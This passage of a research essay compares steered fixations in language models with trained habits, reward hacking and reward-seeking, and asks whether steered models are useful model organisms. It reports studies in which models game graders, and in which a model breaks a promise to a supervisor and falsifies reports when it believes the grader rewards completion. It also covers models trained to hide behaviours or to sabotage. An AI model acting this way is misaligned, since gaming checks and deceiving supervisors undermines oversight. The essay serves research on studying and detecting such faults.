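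Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately trained small open models to mention goblins. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary requests paired with replies that all mentioned goblins, and put the same system prompt before every example. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. The table gives averages over three persona prompts, which tell the model to play a character.

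| Goblin training | Goblin mentions under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only with a persona prompt hardly spread the habit to other prompts, including when the persona prompt copied the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. The same persona training spread the habit widely when it followed goblin training without a system prompt. The persona training added to the effect of the earlier stage, since mentions under other prompts rose from 46.4% to 68.0% even though every new example used the persona prompt.

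Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the helpful assistant a model plays unless prompted otherwise. In their account, this persona influences replies under every prompt, so training that changes it has widespread effects. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, the behaviour generally spread less the further the training prompt's activations were from those of the default persona. The correlation averaged 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

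These results make the fourth and fifth steps more plausible. If goblins from Nerdy answers entered the examples for ordinary conversation, later Nerdy training could spread them further than it would have on its own. But the experiment used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, put a goblin in every example and involved no reward, so the effect in ChatGPT could be much weaker. The researchers also limited the habit's spread by penalizing changes in the model's replies when it had no system prompt. In one model trained under a generic assistant prompt, this reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% without making them rarer under the training prompt.

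### A racing boat and a run of weddings

Reward produced strange repetitive behaviour long before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the course, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

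The agent had learned a very good way to score points. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, notes that rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based. Ignoring any discount for delay, a potential-based reward pays for the change in some measure of progress:

reward for a move = progress after the move − progress before it

A boat that goes around in a circle ends where it started, so these rewards add up to zero. The targets in CoastRunners gave a positive reward on every lap. The CoastRunners reward was therefore flawed from the beginning, whereas the CoinRun agent had a suitable reward and went wrong only when the researchers moved the coin.

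The behavior of an early GPT model at OpenAI looks more like a fixation. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) relays the anecdote from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The team had trained the model too strongly to get high scores from a second model, which rated text for positive sentiment. The GPT model's stories ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The second model probably rated weddings above other happy events, which would make a wedding the highest-scoring continuation of almost any story.

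Most of the transitions made sense, but at least once the model ended the current story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The anecdote is second-hand, the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and Christiano knew of no further investigation.

A later correction to the post does not affect the wedding story. Most of the post's other examples come from text-davinci-002, which janus had believed OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a different method with the same feedback data. A later test, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that text-davinci-002 gave more stereotyped answers than models trained with RLHF. Stereotyped output is therefore not a reliable sign that a model learned from reward.

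One of the text-davinci-002 examples also shows that a habit can persist when the model's answer is edited partway through. Asked whether bugs are real, the model ended its answer with the claim that individuals must decide for themselves. When janus changed words in the middle of the answer and let the model continue, it usually reached much the same conclusion. A system with a goal would also return to its aim after such a change, but a strongly learned template is enough to explain the return here.

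The section break is harder to interpret. janus suggests it may be a small example of power-seeking, because a new story frees the model from the constraints of the old one. A simpler explanation is that training reinforced whatever text tended to come before a high-scoring wedding, including section breaks. If the score covered the whole continuation, as is usual, training could reinforce a sentence that prepared for the wedding as well as the wedding itself. Clamping a feature doesn't train a model to prepare for a subject, which may help explain why the bridge often appeared abruptly.

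### Habits, hacks and reward-seeking

A rewarded habit is behaviour that training made common because it tended to accompany high scores. Mentioning goblins was such a habit, and the answers that did so could still be good. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as the boat did by circling. A model can do either without any concept of reward. It is reward-seeking only if its choices depend on what it believes its grader will reward.

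These differences would show if the grader's preferences changed and the model found out but received no further training. A model with only a goblin habit should keep mentioning goblins, and a model that had learned only one hack should keep using it. A reward-seeking model would switch to whatever it believed the grader now preferred.

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader gave full marks if a test function ran without an error, even when the model had written that function itself. Before training, the model never used this loophole. After training, 49.8% of its replies combined a wrong solution with a test function that always passed. The figure was 53.6% when the prompt told the model to solve problems normally and not to hack the reward.

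The model had therefore learned the hack strongly enough to use it despite an explicit instruction. But the experiment did not test whether the model would look for another loophole if this one were closed, so it does not show whether the model had learned anything beyond this one hack.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The o3 experiment from the previous section was designed to distinguish them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader and compared their behavior.

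To change the beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy's documents claimed that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers focused the documents on what people and graders preferred and avoided describing how AI models behave, because a model could have imitated those descriptions.

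The conflict between the two parties was necessary. In early trials, the documents had described only one party's preference, and the models tended to assume that the other parties shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please users. With opposite preferences, the researchers could measure which party the model followed:

gap = logit(rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the grader prefers the opposite)

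Here logit means log-odds. If a model used a style 80% of the time when the grader supposedly preferred it and 30% of the time when the other party did, the gap would be about 2.2. A model that followed the other party would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four coding evaluations. The researchers suspect that this version had not learned its preference well, but the method could also be biased towards the grader.

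They then applied it to four snapshots of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late snapshot followed the grader more than the early one, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of these other parties disagreed, the gap changed comparatively little. If later snapshots had merely become better at absorbing the documents, every comparison should have been affected, so that explanation is less likely. The increase in following the grader was clear in two of the four main evaluations and uncertain in the other two.

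Another experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The log-odds gaps in the table can be calculated from the percentages.

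| o3 snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot followed the grader in both conditions, which made it honest in one and dishonest in the other. The 9% figure reflects this tendency rather than a commitment to honesty, since the documents in that condition claimed that the leadership wanted the task completed. The snapshot had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so it was the belief that the grader rewarded honesty that changed its behaviour. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

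The method can also test whether learning a hack leads to reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their code. This training raised the average difference in code style in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than that hack, although to very different degrees.

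The main weakness of the o3 result is that it comes from one training run. The fine-tuning could also have changed the models in unintended ways, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to revise the documents and training procedure extensively before the method worked reliably, so a negative result with a new model would be hard to interpret. This may apply to vigji's failure to find the effect in Olmo 3.

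### Which of these cases resemble goals

The table applies the four tests for a goal to each case. The researchers did not design most of these cases as tests of goals, so much of the evidence is incomplete.

| Case | Blocked route | More later for less now | Changed belief | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin habit | No sign of a search for substitutes | No sign | No evidence | The habit spreads, but the model's skills do not serve it |
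| Racing boat | Keeps scoring despite crashes | Waits for targets to reappear | No evidence | No evidence |
| Wedding stories | One section break | Some stories lead up to the wedding | No evidence | Reaches a wedding from many different stories |
| Reward-seeking in o3 | Suggestive: breaks a promise that blocks the task | No evidence | Passes | Appears in several kinds of task, but unevenly |

The goblin habit looks like a fixation. Codex still used its programming skill to write programs and added goblins as decoration. The instruction not to mention creatures could have been a useful test of what the model does when a route is blocked, because a model with the goal of mentioning them might have looked for exceptions. But OpenAI has not published a study of how the model responded.

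The boat does better on the tests in its own lagoon, where it kept collecting points despite fires and collisions, and its timing matched the reappearance of the targets. But a routine that training had fitted to this one lagoon might look much the same. Moving the targets or putting the boat on an unfamiliar course would show whether it could find new ways to score.

The wedding model reached a similar ending from many different beginnings, which is more like pursuing a goal than mentioning a fixed subject at every opportunity is. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus predicted that section breaks would be more common when a story offered no short, plausible route to a wedding. That would mean the model changes how it reaches a wedding to suit the story, but one section break is too little evidence to tell whether it does.

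Reward-seeking is the strongest candidate for a goal, because the late o3 snapshot acted differently when the researchers changed its beliefs about the grader. Similarly, the maze network went to where an altered activation indicated cheese. Steering can affect reward-seeking too. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. These experiments do not show what the model ultimately favours. It might treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, or as a way to avoid being changed by further training.

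### Comparison with a steered fixation

| Case | Source | Spread | If the source is taken away | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge model | A clamp on one feature | Most replies, immediately | The fixation ends | Answers often suffer |
| Goblin habit | A reward for playful style | From one personality to others | The habit can remain in the weights | Mostly intact |
| Racing boat | Points for hitting targets | Known only in one game | Circling would probably continue until retraining | Good at scoring, bad at racing |
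| Wedding stories | A reward for positive sentiment | Apparently all the fiction prompts tried | The habit would probably remain in the weights | Coherent, but with one kind of ending |
| Reward-seeking in o3 | Reinforcement learning | Several kinds of task, unevenly | Behaviour follows the new belief about the grader | Largely intact |

Reward can make an internal feature more active, as a clamp does, but it can do so indirectly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* followed 15 sparse autoencoder features while a model learned to solve math problems. Features that had correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, then levelled off after three to five of the 20 training steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving. Training changed only the layers after the one where the features were measured, so the features could become more active only because the model was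 writing different text. In the bridge model, by contrast, raising the feature changed the text.

The goblin habit had two causes, the Nerdy personality's instructions and the reward, whereas the bridge model's fixation had only one, the clamp. The two causes are easy to confuse when asking whether the goblin habit persisted. Retiring the Nerdy personality removed the instructions under which most of the mentions occurred, so mentions could fall at once without any change to the weights. Removing the reward only prevents further reinforcement and doesn't undo what a model has already learned.

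How much competence a model keeps depends partly on what else the reward measures. If mentioning goblins had usually spoiled answers, the rewards for correct and helpful answers would have discouraged it, so the mentions that remained after training were probably mostly harmless. The sentiment score did not measure whether a story kept its plot, and the points in CoastRunners did not measure the boat's progress in the race. Clamping the feature did nothing to preserve the model's competence.

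A habit that does little damage is also harder to notice. OpenAI points out that no sudden drop in a test score revealed the goblins, and staff found them by counting a word that had caught one researcher's attention. Reward-seeking has no such word to count, and in the late o3 snapshot, researchers could measure it only when they set the grader's supposed wishes against someone else's.

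## Whether a steered model is a useful model organism

OpenAI needed several months to trace the goblin habit to its cause. A researcher who steers an open model towards a subject knows the cause of the fixation from the start and can easily repeat the experiment with another subject. Whether such experiments could help a developer with a similar habit depends on how much a steered fixation has in common with a trained one.

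### What a model organism needs

The post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* introduced the term "model organisms" to alignment research in August 2023 and defined them as "in vitro demonstrations of the kinds of failures that might pose existential threats". An obsession with a bridge is not that kind of failure, so the bridge model is a model organism only in a looser sense.

The post ranks demonstrations of misbehaviour by how realistic they are. In the least realistic, researchers explicitly train or prompt a model to misbehave, which proves only that it can. In more realistic ones, the misbehaviour appears in a training setup that makes it likely, or in normal training. In the most realistic, it appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. Clamping a feature ranks at or below the least realistic level, because the model does not learn the behaviour at all.

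The post also warns that a demonstrated fault may have different causes from the fault that worries researchers. A good model organism should therefore resemble the real fault in its cause and in the changes inside the network, as well as in behaviour, and what researchers learn from it should hold for the real fault. This last requirement matters most, because an organism that correctly predicts which remedies will work is useful even if it is unrealistic in other ways. Similar causes and internal changes mainly give researchers a reason to expect, before they have checked, that results will carry over.

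In the comments on *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader argued that if researchers have to help models towards the fault, their experiments provide little evidence of what models would do unaided. Another thought the amount of help was informative, because a model was unlikely to adopt a behaviour by itself if it takes a lot of explicit training. The steering strength a feature needs cannot be used this way, because it does not indicate how much training would produce the same habit.

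The argument for using steered models anyway has three premises:

1. Researchers know exactly what the fault is.
2. They can switch it on and off and set its strength.
3. What they learn from it carries over to faults that come from training.

### A known and adjustable fault

A researcher who causes a fault by clamping a feature knows which feature changed, at which layer and by how much, but is less certain of the effect on the model. In Anthropic's tests of 29 features, steering also changed traits that the features' descriptions did not mention, so researchers still have to measure the fault they have caused.

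Researchers can also compare the same weights on the same prompt with steering on and off. Fine-tuning can be almost as convenient, so being adjustable is a smaller advantage of steering than it seems. LoRA stores the trained change separately from the original weights, so researchers can remove it or multiply it by any factor. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) combines several trained changes in this way, each with its own strength.

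The useful range of steering strengths is also limited. When Izawa and colleagues steered models towards and away from personas, coherence broke down sooner and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Producing a fixation requires amplification, the direction in which coherence breaks down sooner.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The premise about carrying over is the weakest. The best evidence for it comes from narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training examples concern one subject or task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking a cake, from invented documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, and six to play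 a game in which they give hints about a secret word. One had learned to love cats from number sequences.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 passages of general web text. They compared the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

difference = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

This average contained a lot of information about the training subject, which it would not have if fine-tuning had affected only text about that subject. When the researchers translated the differences into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the type of organism.

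They also steered the fine-tuned models by adding a multiple of the difference to every token. The models' replies to ordinary requests then resembled the training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee", much as the bridge model had put the bridge into a recipe for pretzels.

To measure how informative the differences were, the researchers had GPT-5 agents work out what each model had learned. Some agents saw the token lists and examples of steered replies, while others could only chat with the models. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. An answer generally had to identify the broad subject to get a 2, and include specific details to get a higher grade.

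| What the agent had | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Narrow fine-tuning thus seems to leave something like a weak steering vector that is always on. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a constant push towards one subject helps when every training example is about it. To test this, they took the direction in which the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original model's, and reset the activations along that direction to their original values. Three fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

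However, the steered models had already been through the training, so the result does not show that adding the difference to the original model would create the same behaviour.

The trace also fades when the training data are more varied. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one small Llama model, the trace disappeared at the lower ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drawback was smaller in the other two models tested. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace, and training on a moderately narrow field left a partial one.

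Steering resembles training on narrow data more closely than it resembles the broad training behind commercial models. A steered model may therefore be a good stand-in for a model organism that researchers create from narrow data, but a poor one for a commercial model with a fault like the goblin habit, which came from one reward among many.

### When a constant push can replace fine-tuning

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how fine-tuning can resemble steering. They used LoRA to train Gemma 3 12B on tasks from which it could draw a wider conclusion. In one task, the model learned to choose either the risky or the cautious option in various scenarios, and could afterwards say which kind it tended to choose. In another, it learned distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and had to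 identify the city.

The researchers trained just one layer and recorded what the update added to the activations on 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along the same line. A constant vector extracted from the update reproduced part of its effect, but was less reliable and generalized less well. A steering vector trained directly did at least as well as LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks.

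This is good evidence that training can work through something close to steering. But in the experiments with mathematical functions, the trained vectors had little in common with the obvious vector for the concept, which the researchers got by subtracting the code name's activations from the real function's. Repeating the training also produced noticeably different vectors. A feature that represents a subject, such as the bridge feature, may therefore not be the direction that training would use to make a model fixate on that subject.

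Kunda and colleagues worked out when a constant vector can replace a change to the weights. For a single trained change, their equation comes to this:

activations with the change = h(x) + s·v(x) + r

Here h(x) denotes the original activations for prompt x, s is the strength of the trained change, and v(x) is the shift it causes per unit of strength. The remainder r covers effects not proportional to the strength. A steering vector leaves out r and replaces v(x) with its average over many prompts.

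Suppose half of all requests concern travel, and fine-tuning shifts the activations by 4 units on those and by 0 on the rest. The average shift is 2, so a constant push of 2 is off by 2 on every request. If the shifts were 2.1 and 1.9, it would be off by 0.1. The upper limit on the remainder also grows with the square of the strength. A constant push can therefore reproduce a weak habit that appears everywhere much better than a strong one that depends on context.

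A goal should make behaviour depend on circumstances, but a clamp applies the same push whatever the prompt. This is a serious objection to using clamps to study goals, although a constant push can produce behaviour that varies with the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. They always added the same vector to the last token before the answer, and the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples. The effect disappeared when they restored the original queries in the attention layers, so the vector apparently worked by changing how the model responded to the trigger.

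That vector had been trained for this purpose, whereas nobody had optimized the bridge feature to work with anything else in the prompt. The objection therefore applies to clamping ordinary features, but not to every form of steering.

### Finding the features behind a trained fault

Steering can also test explanations of faults that came from training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. One of their models had learned to give inaccurate health information and then behaved badly in other areas too. Another sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

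An earlier method had looked for features whose activity differed most between a faulty model and a normal one. Such features need not cause the fault, so the researchers instead estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular reply:

contribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the current activations, and ā is their average over many prompts. The slope g is the rate at which the model's loss on the reply changes with the activations. The loss is higher when the model assigns the reply a lower probability. If a feature is 3 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, its estimated contribution is 0.6. A feature that has no effect on the reply scores zero, even if it is very active.

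For each model, the researchers compared good and bad replies to the same prompts and selected the 100 features whose contributions differed most. They then suppressed these features in the faulty model and amplified them in a separate normal one. Compared with 100 features selected by the earlier method, more of these features could change the behaviour in either direction.

The same feature came first in both cases. It responded to heated political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive and extreme text. Amplifying it in a normal model increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. A feature identified in a faulty model thus produced a similar fault in a normal one, which supports the premise that results carry over. But the results also show that one feature can contribute to two different faults, so reproducing a behaviour by steering does not establish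 that the original had the same cause.

A remedy can also carry over from a model to its fine-tuned version. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from the original model and added it to a version that fine-tuning on bad data had made less honest. This raised the fine-tuned model's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4%, so the direction for honesty had evidently survived the fine-tuning. But the vector could have worked whatever had made the model less honest, so its success does not show that the fine-tuning had acted along that direction.

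Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned six models to write insecure code, averaged the resulting shift in activations and added a multiple of it to the original models. All six steered models gave harmful replies to unrelated requests, and did so more often than the fine-tuned versions. Steering with a vector from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the training mattered.

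Compared with the fine-tuned models, the steered models had more of the broad fault and less of the narrow habit of bringing up code where it did not belong. The result also depended on the steering strength. The fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.5 27B gave coherent harmful replies to 19.8% of 313 requests. The original model did so for 0.3% when the average shift was added at its natural size, and for 37.4% at 2.5 times that size. At five times, the figure was zero, because only four replies were coherent enough to count.

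Steering at the natural size may have had so little effect because the researchers steered only a few layers, and only while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. Even so, the experiment shows that a steered model can reveal what kind of behaviour a learned shift promotes without predicting how often the trained model will show it.

### What steering leaves out

A clamp has no training history, so it cannot show why training produced one goal rather than another, as the experiments with maze agents can. Steering may also put a network into states it never reaches otherwise. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, there is zero probability that any prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. They also searched for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters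 or fewer. Their algorithm could recover a prompt token by token from unsteered activations, but it failed at the first token of every steered example.

An exact match is a very strict standard. The number of possible prompts is finite while activations can vary continuously, so even a tiny random change to them would almost certainly produce a state that no prompt can. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations are to natural ones. They also compared steering with prompts, whereas the question here is whether training could produce similar states. Training changes the weights, so it could allow states that no prompt could produce before.

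In another experiment, they gave a model up to 64 examples of the behaviour that steering had produced. With enough examples, the model began to behave the same way, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Similar behaviour can therefore come from quite different internal states, even in one model with fixed weights.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) suggests one reason steering can lead to unnatural states. In its experiments, a model's predictions were steered from one distribution of numbers to another. Natural activations for these distributions lay along a curve, so steering in a straight line moved the activations off the curve and produced predictions that fitted the target poorly. Steering along the curve worked much better. A tenfold clamp is also a long push in a straight line, so it may have the same effect, but nobody has mapped the natural activations around the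 bridge feature.

The loss of coherence is better established. The CoinRun agent kept its skills when it pursued the wrong outcome, but strong steering usually makes a model's replies worse. The closest existing comparison between training and steering is *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which used both fine-tuning and steering to give three models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or malicious. Another model then judged which replies were more coherent, given the persona they were meant to express. It preferred the fine-tuned version in 78% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, 82% for Gemma 3 4B and 94% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

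Maiya and colleagues found the steering strength hard to tune, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. But the trained models also kept most of their general abilities, except for the model with the malicious persona, whose training had included subtly wrong answers.

They also tested how firmly each persona held by telling the models to stop role-playing and respond naturally. On average, the trained personas persisted most. Steered personas persisted fairly well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained and steered models can therefore have a similar style but respond differently to the same instruction, and the size of the difference depends on the underlying model.

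### Models with trained hidden behaviours

The main alternative to a steered model is one that researchers have trained to have a hidden fault. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in the models that score replies during RLHF, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released an open version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). This organism resembles a model with a wrong goal more closely than the bridge model does, because its single objective of getting high scores can lead to different habits depending on which biases apply.

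In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 models. They worked mostly with Llama 3.3 70B and trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, defending the dignity of inanimate objects or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

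The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. It averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that examine or change activations helped somewhat on the easiest group but tended to make results worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. If findings carry over so poorly between two ways of training the same behaviour, researchers should not assume that they carry over from steering to training.

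Steering towards honesty was also a poor investigative tool. It lowered the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

Trained model organisms also have weaknesses. The AuditBench models were made by narrow fine-tuning, so they may be easier to investigate than models whose faults emerged from broad training. They may also have faults that nobody planted. One of the 14 behaviours is a secret wish for the user to become emotionally attached, but training on examples of it could equally well teach a habit rather than a goal. The benchmark did not apply anything like the four tests for a goal.

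Other model organisms test whether auditors can recognise a fault that the model does not hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. A steered model could be used in the same way, but a fixation that appears in most replies would make the test very easy.

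The table compares the two kinds of organism on five questions.

| Question | Steered model | Model with a trained hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the network represent a known concept? | Well suited, because researchers can change one feature and observe the effect | Less direct, because training may change many things at once |
| Does a detector of faults work? | Useful as a first check, because researchers know the size and place of the change | Better, especially with several training methods and models that conceal the fault |
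| How does a model resist a disturbance? | Well suited, because the disturbance continues while the model recovers | Less suited, because training may also change the mechanism of recovery |
| How do goals form? | Unsuitable, because the model learns nothing | Limited, because most learned from examples or documents; agents trained by reward are better |
| How will a trained fault behave in new situations? | Weak, because the push may not vary as the trained change does | Better, but narrow training may make the fault unrealistic |

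The resistance experiments with Llama 3.3 70B are a good use of steering because they tested how the model responded to the steering itself, so the steering did not have to resemble a trained goal.

### Training and steering the same fixation

Maiya and colleagues compared trained and steered personas for coherence and under adversarial prompts, but did not test whether the same remedies would remove both. To test this, an experiment could use different methods to give copies of one open model the same fixation, for example on the Eiffel Tower.

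| Copy | Source of the fixation |
|---|---|
| Clamped | A clamp on the feature for the tower |
| Trained by imitation | Fine-tuning on the clamped copy's replies, mixed with unrelated text |
| Trained by reward | Reinforcement learning that rewards both mentioning the tower and answering the request |
| Shifted | The original model plus the average shift in activations found in the reward-trained copy |

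The researchers would first adjust the copies until each mentioned the tower in, say, 60% of replies and answered requests about equally well. Otherwise, they might mistake a stronger fixation for a different kind. If the clamped copy could not match the others' quality, that would be evidence against using it to study competent pursuit of a wrong goal. They would also need two controls, the unaltered model and a copy steered by the same amount in a random direction.

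Researchers would then apply the four tests for a goal to every copy, including the trial in which a copy gets access to a publishing tool by staying silent about the subject. The reward-trained copy might pass tests that the clamped copy fails. If both failed, the reward probably taught only a habit, and a clamp could still be a reasonable model of it.

Researchers would then try the same remedies on every copy: instructing it to stay on topic, fine-tuning it further on ordinary replies, and suppressing related features in later layers. Subtracting the clamp's own vector should not count as a remedy, because it is bound to work on the clamped copy. If the clamp stayed on during fine-tuning, the weights might change to counteract it, so researchers would have to test the model with the clamp both on and off.

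The most useful measure would be how well results in the clamped copy predict results in the others. Suppose an instruction cuts mentions from 60% to 10% in the clamped copy but only to 50% in the reward-trained one, while further fine-tuning does the reverse. A developer who relied on the clamped copy would choose the wrong remedy. If the remedies instead ranked in much the same order in all the copies, across 20 subjects and several training runs, developers could use steered models to screen remedies for trained fixations with little compute, even though the two kinds of fixation arise differently.

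If the clamped copy predicted the reward-trained copy poorly, the shifted copy would help explain why. If the shifted copy predicted it well, the problem would be the choice of feature, and researchers could look for a better direction. If the shifted copy also predicted it poorly, the average shift would have left out something important about the trained fixation, such as how it varies with the request.
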